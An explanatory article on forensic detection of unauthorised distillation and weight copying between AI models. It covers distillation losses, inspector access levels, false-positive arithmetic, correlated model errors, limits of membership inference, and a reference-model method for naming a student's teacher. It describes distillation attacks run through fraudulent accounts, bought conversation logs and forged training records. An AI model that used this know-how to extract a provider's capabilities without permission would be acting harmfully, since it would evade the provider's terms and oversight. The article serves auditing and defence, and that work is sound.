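# Detecting stolen data and distillation from the models and machines built with them

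## What passes from one builder to another, and what an inspector can examine

Capability transfer means gaining an ability by using another party's data, code, weights or outputs instead of developing it independently. A software company does this when it trains a chatbot on a competitor's answers, and a state does it when it builds a weapon from another state's drawings. Some transfers are open and paid for, some are theft, and many fall in between. If the builder doesn't disclose a transfer, an outsider can examine only the finished product and any surviving records.

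Abilities can pass from one builder to another in three ways. The most direct is to copy an AI model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone who takes the file of weights gets the whole ability at once and can run the model unchanged or train it further. The copy starts out identical to the original, so an inspector who has both files can compare them number by number.

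Another route is distillation, in which the second builder asks the model questions and trains its own model on the answers, without taking the file. The model that answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on the answers is called the student. The student has its own weights, often in a different number and arrangement from the teacher's, so an inspector has to look for evidence of the teacher in the student's behaviour.

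A builder can also work from stolen design data or simulation code, such as blueprints, test measurements, or a program that predicts how a design will perform. The best-known case is the legacy code, a nuclear weapons simulation program adjusted to fit the results of past explosive tests. The AI counterpart would be another laboratory's training code. The builder uses the stolen material during development, and the finished machine need not contain any of it.

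### How distillation works

The builder chooses prompts, collects the teacher's answers, filters them and trains the student. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, published the whole procedure with counts. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly mathematics, and sent each one to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, which returned a solution and a reasoning trace (the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer). Dropping failed requests left 54,116 questions, and dropping badly formatted ones left 51,581. They then removed every question that either of two models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family could solve, which left 24,496, and drew 1,000 from these across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. They did not require the answers to be correct, and their own grader passed only 53.6% of the final 1,000. Training a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on this set took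 26 minutes on 16 processors, or about seven processor-hours.

The training step itself is ordinary. It pushes down a loss, which here is the average negative log-probability that the student gives to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the teacher's answers:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{J_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,j}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<j}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of prompts, $x_i$ is the $i$-th prompt, and $y_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of the teacher's answer to it. $y_{i,<j}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the same answer, $J_i$ for the answer's length in tokens, and $M$ for the total length of all the answers. $\theta$ stands for the student's weights, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a student with those weights gives to a token. A token of the teacher's answer adds about 4.6 to the sum if the student gives it a probability of 0.01, and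 about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Training changes $\theta$ in small steps to make the teacher's wording more probable.

The teacher affects this formula only through its text, $y$, and the formula would be the same if a human had written that text. The student's weights therefore don't record where the text came from, and any trace of the teacher has to be in which words the student has learned to give high probability.

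In a smaller example, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collected answers to 1,000 of the s1 questions from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion weights. They cut each answer off at 2,048 tokens and trained Qwen-2.5-3B, which has 3 billion weights, on the result. In the formula, $N$ is 1,000 and no $J_i$ exceeds 2,048. Training made three passes through the data in batches of 16, adjusting the weights fewer than 200 times. The student's score rose from 39.8% to 53.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 75.8% to 79.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

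Commercial practice can be much more elaborate. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a February 2026 letter in which OpenAI described pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences. A teacher can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that had Claude score answers against a rubric so that another model could learn from the scores by trial and error. A student can learn this way without training on any text the teacher wrote, so the loss above does not describe its training.

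### Text or full probabilities

A teacher computes more than it prints. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. A builder who can see all these probabilities can train the student to match them. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, compared the two methods for machine translation. For a single answer, the loss on full probabilities is

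$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k\in V} q(k\mid x, y_{<j})\,\log p_\theta(k\mid x, y_{<j})$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, $k$ runs over every token in it, and $q$ is the teacher's probability for that token. Training on text is what remains when $q$ becomes 1 for the token that the teacher wrote and 0 for all the rest. (The formula also presupposes that teacher and student share a vocabulary.)

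*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) explains why the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers help train another network. A network that reads handwritten digits may give one image of a 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and reverse those chances for another 2. A student network that matches these probabilities learns which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. In one experiment, a large network made 67 test errors. A smaller one made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities.

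They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they corrected its bias against answering "3". They chose the correction that worked best on the test set. An inspector who found no 3s among the training images therefore could not conclude that the student had learned to read them without the teacher.

Full probabilities take up far more space than text. The vocabulary in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) has 151,936 tokens, so at two bytes per number, the probabilities for a 2,048-token answer would take about 620 megabytes, compared with about eight kilobytes for the text. A builder can keep only the most probable tokens at each position, though keeping too few can produce a worse student. Access is a bigger obstacle than size. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*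 (2026) notes that many closed models do not expose these probabilities to customers. A developer with its own teacher can get them directly. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of open-weight models, describes training smaller models on a large model's token probabilities.

Other builders mostly work from text the teacher has written, as does most recent distillation of language models, according to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026). This may not be a disadvantage. Kim and Rush found that students trained on the teacher's own translations beat those trained to match its word probabilities in English–German and roughly equalled them in Thai–English. An inspector investigating a suspected unauthorised student should probably expect it to have been trained on the teacher's text.

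### Did it happen, from whom, and how much?

Public arguments about distillation tend to run these questions together, and evidence on one of them often does nothing for the others.

Transfer can happen without benefiting the builder. Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 students and set 5 aside because the training had not improved them on both mathematics tests. Those 5 were still distilled from a teacher, so a correct test for distillation should flag them.

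Rawat and colleagues separate identifying a student's teacher from detecting distillation, because a procedure that ranks four candidate teachers will put one of them first even if the student had no teacher. Only identification assumes that the true teacher is among the candidates. A student may also have more than one teacher. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report of November 2026, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. Rawat and colleagues do not know which model their method would name when one writes the answers and another rewrites them.

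Measuring how much of a model's capability came from the teacher requires comparing it with the model the builder would have made without that teacher, which usually does not exist. The 3-billion-parameter example has a close substitute. The student gained 13.6 points on MATH500 when trained on GPT-OSS-120B's answers. The same student gained 2.8 points when trained on answers to s1 questions from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. That is 14 problems out of 500, which could be chance. So most of the gain seems to have depended on which model wrote the answers, not just on having good questions. But GPT-OSS-120B's answers came with reasoning traces and Llama's did not, so the form of the text may account for part of the difference.

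Credit is even harder to assign for the s1 model, which was distilled from Gemini. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the Qwen model it was built from solved 8 before distillation and 15 after. The score rose to 17 when Muennighoff and colleagues made the model keep thinking by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop, a technique that did not come from Gemini. Models trained on cruder selections of 1,000 examples from the same pool of Gemini answers, including a random selection, did about 30% worse on that competition on average. The seven-problem gain from distillation required both Gemini's text and the team's selection, and there is no clean way to divide it between them.

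Inspectors of a commercial model rarely have any comparison runs, so people can disagree outright about how much distillation contributed. In The Straits Times, a US official says Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

### Permission

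Even complete answers to all three questions would not settle whether the builder was allowed to do it. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the same announcement that accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through fraudulent accounts, and notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models. Elon Musk told a federal court that it is "standard practice", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*. Reuters states in The Straits Times that distillation is not illegal, but adds that OpenAI's terms restrict using outputs to develop competing models, that Anthropic's terms require permission, and that US officials think some large-scale collection may amount to intellectual property theft. The legal argument is far from over, and Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects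 that Washington cannot call it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing and an attack when Chinese ones train on American outputs.

Distillation is unauthorised because of a contract, a law, or the way the builder got access. Suppose three builders hold the same 1,000 answers. One bought them under licence, one downloaded them from a public dataset, and one collected them through false accounts. The text and the loss are the same for all three, and with the same settings the trained weights are too. An inspector therefore can't tell from the model whether the builder had permission, and has to check agreements and account records.

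### What an inspector may hold

The usual labels for degrees of access vary in meaning between papers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "black-box" for putting in questions and reading outputs, "grey-box" for partial views such as token probabilities, "white-box" for access to the weights, and "outside-the-box" for information about how the developer built and deployed the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes a deployer's logs as grey-box and training data as white-box. Rawat and colleagues call their method black-box although it needs token probabilities. It is safer to name the materials an inspector can examine. In the table, a "reference model" is an earlier or related model, presumed not trained on the suspected teacher, that the inspector compares with the model in question.

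| The inspector holds | Did transfer happen? | From whom? | How much came from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Hints, from style and shared mistakes | Hints, among named candidates | No |
| Token probabilities | Statistical evidence, given a good reference model | Statistical evidence, if the teacher is a candidate | No |
| Weights | Direct comparison for copied weights; for distillation, little beyond the row above | The same | Rarely |
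| Training records | Yes, if complete and genuine | Yes, if they name the source of each text | Sometimes, by retraining without the teacher's text |
| Provider logs | They show that answers went out, not that anyone trained on them | The teacher is known; the logs point to the customer | Only the volume and subjects of the requests |

Anyone with an account can collect a model's answers. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) tested whether a judge could tell a teacher's responses from its student's, and found that distillation made this harder but not impossible. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) reports perfect detection from text alone in a test with a DeepSeek model as the teacher. Its method trains stand-in models on the outputs of the teacher and the suspected student. Success on known cases doesn't show how often such a test would wrongly flag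 an independently built model.

Token probabilities let the inspector compute the loss on any text. In the small example, the inspector would feed GPT-OSS-120B's answers to the student and to the original Qwen-2.5-3B, then check whether the student assigns them unusually high probability compared with the original. Someone with the weights can do this too, and can also compare the weights with another model's. Everybody has this level of access to open-weight models. Having the weights does not give an inspector the training data, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors with white-box access typically do not get it.

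In the small example, an inspector could quickly learn most of what happened from the training records, which would include a file of 1,000 prompts and answers, a script that names the teacher, and the saved base model. The inspector could also repeat the training without the file and measure the difference. This takes little compute for a model with 3 billion weights but is impractical for the largest models. The European Union already requires some disclosure of this kind by law. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a minimum for what providers of general-purpose models publish about their training data. It has a heading for synthetic data, which according to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data site, covers data made with other AI models, including by distillation. But the developer writes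 the summary, and a developer with something to hide has an incentive to disclose little under that heading.

Provider logs (the teacher's owner's records of accounts, requests and responses) come last in the list because outsiders almost never see them, though they do not contain everything listed above them. An inspector with logs knows which model was the teacher but has to infer the student. Anthropic used internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and timing to tie accounts to particular laboratories. A thousand requests from one customer, as in the small example, would hardly stand out. Because GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight model, Rawat and colleagues could run it on their own machines, where no provider keeps a log. Even with a closed model, the teacher's words can reach a student whose builder never opened an account. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn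 authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have been purchasing records of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

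## When similarity is evidence of copying

An inspector without provider logs or training records has to rely on similarities between models. The subject model (the one whose origin is in dispute) may give answers like the suspected teacher's or assign unusually high probability to the teacher's text. These similarities are stronger evidence of distillation if models with no connection to the teacher rarely show them.

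### From a positive test to a probability

The odds form of Bayes' rule makes the dependence exact:

$$\frac{P(C\mid E)}{P(\bar{C}\mid E)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\bar{C})}\times\frac{P(E\mid C)}{P(E\mid \bar{C})}$$

Here $C$ is the claim that the builder distilled the teacher, $\bar{C}$ is the claim that it did not, and $E$ is the test result. The left side is the odds of distillation after the test. The right side multiplies the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio, which is how often students produce this result divided by how often independent models do.

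Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is a student, which is odds of 1 to 4, and has a test that flags 90% of students and 10% of independent models. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a positive result raises the odds to 9 to 4, a probability of 9/13, or about 69%. Equivalently, among 100 such suspects, the test would flag 18 of the 20 students and 8 of the 80 independent models, so 8 of the 26 accusations, nearly a third, would be false.

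Catching every student instead of 90% of them would raise the 69% only to 71%. Cutting the false positive rate (the share of independently built models that the test wrongly flags) from 10% to 1% would raise it to 96%. If the starting suspicion were 2% instead of 20%, a positive result from the original test would raise that suspicion to only about 16%.

A false positive rate measured on one set of models may not hold for the next suspect. Rawat and colleagues ran 19 trials in which the student's real teacher was missing from the list of candidates, so any match was false. Their test produced no false matches when they had calibrated it on other students of the same teacher, but 5 when they had not. Even zero false matches in 19 trials is weak evidence of a low rate, because a test with a real false positive rate of 15% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

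A positive result from a second test with the same rates as the first would raise the 69% to 95%, provided that the two tests' false alarms were unrelated. This is a strong assumption because independent models have so much in common.

### Why independent models resemble each other

Developers train on much of the same public web, and a growing part of it comes from AI models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 a year in the two years before. It is lowest on the most heavily linked sites (11.6%) and highest on the least linked (27.5%). The proportion in a training set may differ, because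 these are shares of pages rather than words and developers filter the web before training on it. Still, a developer who crawls the web today will probably collect a lot of other companies' chatbot output without querying any chatbot.

Models' answers can also match because of shared habits of language. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. In 80.5% of the 750 answers, the metaphor was a river. If independent models give this answer 80.5% of the time, even a student model that always gave it would produce a likelihood ratio of only 1.24, which raises a 20% probability of copying to 24%.

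Two models may also be similar because both learned from a third. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes a system that reads papers, dataset descriptions and code to trace each model's declared sources, and then the sources of those sources. Starting from four unusually well-documented releases, it found 1,060 dependencies that passed a check by another AI model. Alibaba's Qwen models had directly shaped 167 other models and datasets, and Meta's Llama models had directly shaped 157. The true numbers are probably higher, because the system finds only what developers disclose.

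Influence can also pass along a chain, where A trains B and B trains C. The main text of the paper on DR Tulu, an open research model, attributes the model's training data to OpenAI models. The appendix mentions further data from a tool called ScholarQA, whose code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. DR Tulu could therefore resemble Claude even though its builders never set out to distil Claude. In some chains, none of the first model's text reaches the last one. For example, a Llama model rated web pages for educational value, a classifier trained on those ratings selected pages for a mathematics dataset, and the model SmolLM3 trained on those pages. Adhikesaven and colleagues found chains of up to eight links, including some dependencies that the developers themselves had not known about.

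If two models both learned from a third, their resemblance can lead to a false accusation that one copied the other. When Rawat and colleagues looked for a teacher of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the top candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview. But all three models may have learned from o1, an earlier OpenAI model. If so, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1 could resemble each other without either having learned from the other. Rawat and colleagues call their conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain.

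The odds calculation can include the effect of a common ancestor. Suppose that 20 of the 80 non-students learned from a model that also taught the suspected teacher, and that the test flags half of these 20 and 10% of the other 60. There are then 16 false alarms instead of 8, and the probability of copying after a positive result drops from 69% to 53%. An inspector who measured the 10% rate on models without a common ancestor would still calculate 69%.

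### How often different models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that the usual measure of overlap, the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, rises with accuracy by chance. Two unrelated models that each score 90% should agree in this sense on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and two that each score 60% should agree on 52%. Matching wrong answers are more informative, since there are usually several ways to be wrong.

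*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, it was 60%, compared with 33%. Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than random choice would predict.

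Models' wrong answers should match more often than random choice would predict, because people who write exam questions include wrong options meant to tempt. Some of the excess would presumably remain between models that shared no data. Whatever the cause, 60% agreement on questions both models get wrong is ordinary on Helm and can't support an accusation by itself.

More accurate models also make more similar errors. According to Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation above average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points. This complicates distillation investigations, because most disputes involve models near the top of the rankings.

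An extremely close match suggests a direct connection between two models. On the Helm leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Both missed roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the test, and gave different wrong answers to about four of them. By comparison, two Llama models from the same family agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. The match may instead come from a mix-up in the leaderboard's records, and it doesn't distinguish copying from a licence.

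For free-form answers, even choosing the baseline is difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined a study that argued that language models converge on the same ideas and treated a similarity score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some convergence may be real, but much of the apparent effect came from answering the same question.

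### The missing comparison

All of this assumes that someone can measure how independent models behave. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that for large commercial models nobody can. Their subject is membership inference, a test of whether particular data were used to train a model, but the argument carries over to distillation, where the data are the teacher's answers. For a text $x$, the false positive rate is

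$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f,x)\in S\,\right]$$

where $D_0$ is the developer's training data without $x$, $f$ is a model trained on it, $T$ is the quantity the test measures (such as the model's loss on $x$), and $S$ is the range of values that counts as positive. The probability is over repeated trainings without $x$. An inspector has one finished model, does not know what is in $D_0$, and could not afford to retrain the model anyway.

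Zhang and colleagues reject three substitutes for the missing model. The most common is to run the test on texts that cannot have been in the training data, such as news articles published after training ended. But these articles mention later events, and the model may assign them a lower probability for that reason alone. Another is to compare texts from just before and just after the training cutoff. This removes most of the difference between the two sets but does not test older texts. The stated cutoff may also be inaccurate, and if the developer collected the source long before the cutoff, the test will not detect it.

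Even small differences can spoil such a comparison. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes an experiment in which one author's blog posts on related topics were split at random into two closely matched sets, and a model was trained on one of them. A standard test that pools evidence over many texts wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on posts it had never received. To address this, the paper proposes generating artificial comparison texts.

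The third substitute is to compare a published text with unpublished drafts of it. Zhang and colleagues object to this with a thought experiment. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that the book could equally well have been about Leo Osborne. A developer then trains a model on the web but removes every excerpt of the books. The model will still assign a higher probability to the real text than to the Leo Osborne version, because publication led to reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles that mention Harry Potter, and these are still in the training data. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) makes the related point that a positive score may come from near-copies in the training data when the record itself was never there.

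The problem seems worse for distillation. Users of a popular chatbot post its answers, quote them and edit them into their own pages, so releasing the teacher changes the training data of later models. The inspector needs a model whose builder trained it on that same altered web without collecting answers from the teacher.

Visokay and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with programs that detect AI-written text. They could estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human authors by using web pages archived before 2022, which are almost all human-written. Models from before 2022 are not a useful baseline for a model from 2026. Rawat and colleagues tried comparing GPT-OSS with the old GPT-2 XL and considered the comparison unreliable.

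Zhang and colleagues do allow exceptions. If the owner of a text chose part of it at random, the arithmetic no longer requires retraining. A news publisher might add a random nine-digit number to each article. The inspector later ranks the model's loss on the real number against its loss on the alternatives. If the model's training had nothing to do with the number, the chance that it ranks among the $k$ lowest of $|\mathcal{X}|$ possibilities is at most

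$$\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

so a number in the lowest 1% gives a false positive rate of at most 1%. Such planted items are called canaries, and a watermark, a statistical pattern placed in the text on purpose, works on the same principle.

They also accept verbatim extraction, where a short prompt makes the model reproduce a long passage. Reproducing several sentences of a news article is convincing because many other continuations were plausible, although nobody can count them exactly. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because that continuation is the obvious one. In a distillation dispute, extraction would show that the teacher's words were in the training data, but the builder could have found them on a web page rather than taking them from the teacher directly.

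*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes auditing models with random strings that already occur in training data, such as cryptographic hashes and shortened web addresses. An auditor can generate as many new strings of the same format as needed for comparison. The method doesn't require planting anything in advance, but it needs a dataset that contains such strings, and a teacher model's solutions to mathematics problems probably contain few.

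*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2. Training had a measurable effect, but ordinary membership tests largely failed to detect it. The tests worked better on short posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange when comparison posts from the same domain were available, and gave much weaker evidence for long documents. Outside the favourable cases, the tests' error rates were too high to support an individual accusation. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion, attributing most of the signal in existing tests to vocabulary and differences between sources.

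For small models, the inspector can train other models for comparison. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained some models on a teacher's reasoning traces and others only on reference answers, then used both groups to interpret a suspect's score. The test caught every distilled suspect at a 2% significance level. But that level may not hold for a suspect that learned to reason from a third model, because none of their independent models had done that. The approach also requires training many models, which is practical at 3 billion weights but hardly practical at the size of the leading commercial models.

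### Access, similarity and shared errors

Copyright law has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Copyright owners seldom have a witness, so American courts let them prove copying indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. In the odds calculation, access raises the starting odds and similarity supplies the likelihood ratio. The defendant can reply that both works drew on a common source.

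Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared facts, because people working independently are unlikely to make the same ones. Two accurate maps of the same town will look alike, but an invented street is unlikely to appear on both unless it was copied. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, a Kansas telephone company had refused to license its directory to Feist, a publisher of regional directories, and Feist used the listings anyway. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's directory, 1,309 were identical to the telephone company's, including four fictitious entries that the company had inserted to catch copiers. Anyone compiling the same names and numbers could have produced the other 1,305, but the four fictitious entries almost certainly came from the company's directory.

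Feist still won. The Court held that copying the names, towns and telephone numbers was not infringement, because an alphabetical list of them was not original enough for copyright to protect.

Both parts of the legal test are less useful for language models. Few people had seen an unpublished song or manuscript, so access narrowed the list of suspects, but anyone with an account can question a commercial chatbot. Most of the shared errors that Kim and colleagues counted are also weak evidence, because unrelated models can choose the same tempting option. Such matches are closer to the 1,305 genuine entries than to the fictitious subscribers. Arbitrary errors, such as the same nonexistent book credited to the same invented author, are better evidence if they aren't already circulating on the web. Some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence, but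 Zhang and colleagues note that a model could have learned to do that from the books' Wikipedia pages.

### Different histories, the same model

Even perfect measurements would leave some cases undecided, because different training data can produce the same model. For example, a model with a single weight that learns the average of its data ends at 2 whether it is trained on 1 and 3 or on 2 and 2. *Supervised Machine Learning with Plausible Deniability* (2021) calls a training set deniable if some other set would have led to the same function. The deniability is plausible if the other set has the same statistical distribution, so that nobody can dismiss it as artificial.

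*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves a more general result for models trained in many small steps, each using a small batch of examples. If each of two datasets can exactly reproduce every step the other allows, both lead to the same set of possible models. When two training histories end in identical models, every test of behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a 20% suspicion stays at 20%. Examining the weights doesn't help either, since they are also identical.

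Large language models are unlikely to match exactly by accident. But an inspector can ask only a limited number of questions, so the test may not distinguish a near match from an exact one. If two models' answers differ on one question in a million, an inspector who asks 10,000 questions chosen at random has a 99% chance of finding no difference.

A dishonest developer could try to exploit the theorem by presenting a false training record that replaces the stolen data with permitted data at each step. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that forgeries made with existing methods are easy to detect, because the substituted batches don't reproduce the original steps closely enough. An inspector can catch the forgery by recomputing the steps, but only if the developer hands over a step-by-step record.

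## Experiments on the traces that ordinary outputs leave in a student model

An inspector can't retrain a commercial model without the suspected teacher's answers, but may be able to get an earlier version of it. Rawat and colleagues at Berkeley, the University of Southern California and OpenAI use that earlier version as the reference model. They measure how much easier each candidate teacher's writing became to predict between the two versions. If the builder trained on one teacher's answers in the meantime, that teacher's writing should show the largest improvement.

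### Scoring the candidates

The inspector sends the same public questions to every candidate teacher and computes the loss that both models give to each answer. For a question $x$ and the answer $y^{(k)}$ from candidate $k$, the score is

$$f_k(x)=\ell_R\left(x,y^{(k)}\right)-\ell_S\left(x,y^{(k)}\right)$$

where $\ell_R$ is the reference model's average loss per token and $\ell_S$ is the subject model's. The inspector averages the scores over all the questions, and the candidate with the highest average is the likeliest teacher. Here is an example with invented losses:

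| Candidate | Reference model's loss | Subject model's loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.40 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| C | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

B's text is the easiest for the subject model to predict, but it is also the easiest for the reference model, perhaps because B writes in a very regular style. Subtracting the subject model's loss from the reference model's loss removes this advantage and puts A first. In the experiments by Rawat and colleagues, the subject model's loss alone identified the right teacher for 2 of 19 students, while the difference between the two losses identified it for all 19.

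The subtraction fails if the reference model has also learned from the teacher. The reference model's loss on A's text would then be close to 0.95, so A's score would be close to zero.

### Naming the teacher

Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students, one for each combination of four base models of 1.5 to 4 billion weights, three teachers and two sets of mathematics questions. The teachers were GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which write reasoning traces, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which does not. They kept the 19 students that had improved and added Google's Gemma-3-27B as a fourth candidate, though it had taught none of them. They tested each student on questions from the set it had not trained on, using the student's own base model as the reference. The method identified the correct teacher for all 19 students, whereas guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. It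 also identified every teacher when the test used programming questions, although the students had trained only on mathematics.

Rawat and colleagues saved copies of one base model as it trained on each teacher's answers, and the right teacher ranked first in all three cases after only 32 examples. But the student had learned nothing else since the reference version. A few dozen answers mixed into millions of other documents would presumably be much harder to find.

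Rawat and colleagues then tested seven released models whose builders had disclosed DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. DeepSeek had made six of them, and the seventh was s1.1-32B, a successor to the s1 model. The ten candidate teachers included three Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3. They did not know which questions DeepSeek had used in training, but R1 still ranked first for all seven models on both question sets.

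When Rawat and colleagues removed R1's reasoning traces and scored only its final answers, the method identified none of the seven. R1's responses to the s1 questions average 5,086 words with the trace and 284 without it, so about 94% of the text was missing. They conclude that the method is most reliable for teachers that show their full traces, which many closed models don't. But the failure may depend on whether the student was trained on traces, because Llama's students had learned from answers without them and the method still identified their teacher every time. The method is probably least reliable when a student learned from traces the inspector can't obtain.

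The choice of reference model can matter just as much. For a student built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and taught by GPT-OSS-120B, an older Llama model worked as the reference if Meta had trained it to follow instructions. Using either of two Llama models without that training, including the student's direct ancestor, led to the wrong teacher being identified. With such a reference, the score also reflects everything the student gained from instruction training, which can favour another candidate.

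Unusual prompts also make the teacher harder to identify. Rawat and colleagues had Llama answer in a special format, trained four students on the results, and did not use the format in the test. The method identified the teacher of two students, and of a third once the researchers had shown each candidate some of that student's answers to imitate.

### Establishing that there was a teacher

Since a ranking always puts some candidate first, Rawat and colleagues use the margin between the top two average scores to decide whether there was a teacher. In the invented example, this is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. They compare the margin with a threshold, which they set using models of known origin, and then test whether the excess could be an accident of which questions they asked:

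$$t=\frac{\delta-\tau}{s/\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the margin, $\tau$ is the threshold, $N$ is the number of questions, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the per-question gap between the top two candidates. The threshold that worked best on their own students was 0.067. With 200 questions and an invented $s$ of 0.5, $t$ is about 3.8, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000 times if the true margin were at the threshold. They multiply this probability by 3, because A was the best of four candidates, and get 0.0003. A model counts as distilled only if the result is below 0.05 on both question sets and both point to the same teacher. (They switch to a rank-based test when the gaps don't follow a normal distribution.)

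Now suppose A was the real teacher but the inspector did not think to include it. C then ranks first with a margin of 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, which gives a $t$ of about 2.3 and a corrected probability of 0.02. If the other question set agreed, the inspector would accuse C, which taught the student nothing and only writes somewhat like A. The significance test can't prevent this mistake because it checks whether the margin would hold up with different questions and assumes that 0.067 is the right threshold.

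Rawat and colleagues measured how often this happens by removing each student's teacher from the list. They set the threshold in two ways, with and without other students of the same teacher among the calibration models:

| Real teacher | Detected when listed | False matches, teacher known from calibration | False matches, teacher absent from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
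| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

They also counted how often comparing the margin with the threshold, without the significance test, correctly showed whether the real teacher was on the list. It was right in 82.9% of 76 trials when calibration had included the teacher and in 60.5% when it had not, compared with 50% for guessing. They suggest this is because the two reasoning teachers leave large margins and Llama leaves small ones. A threshold low enough for Llama's students accepts wrong matches for the others, while a higher one misses Llama's students. They call this suggestive because they tested only three teachers.

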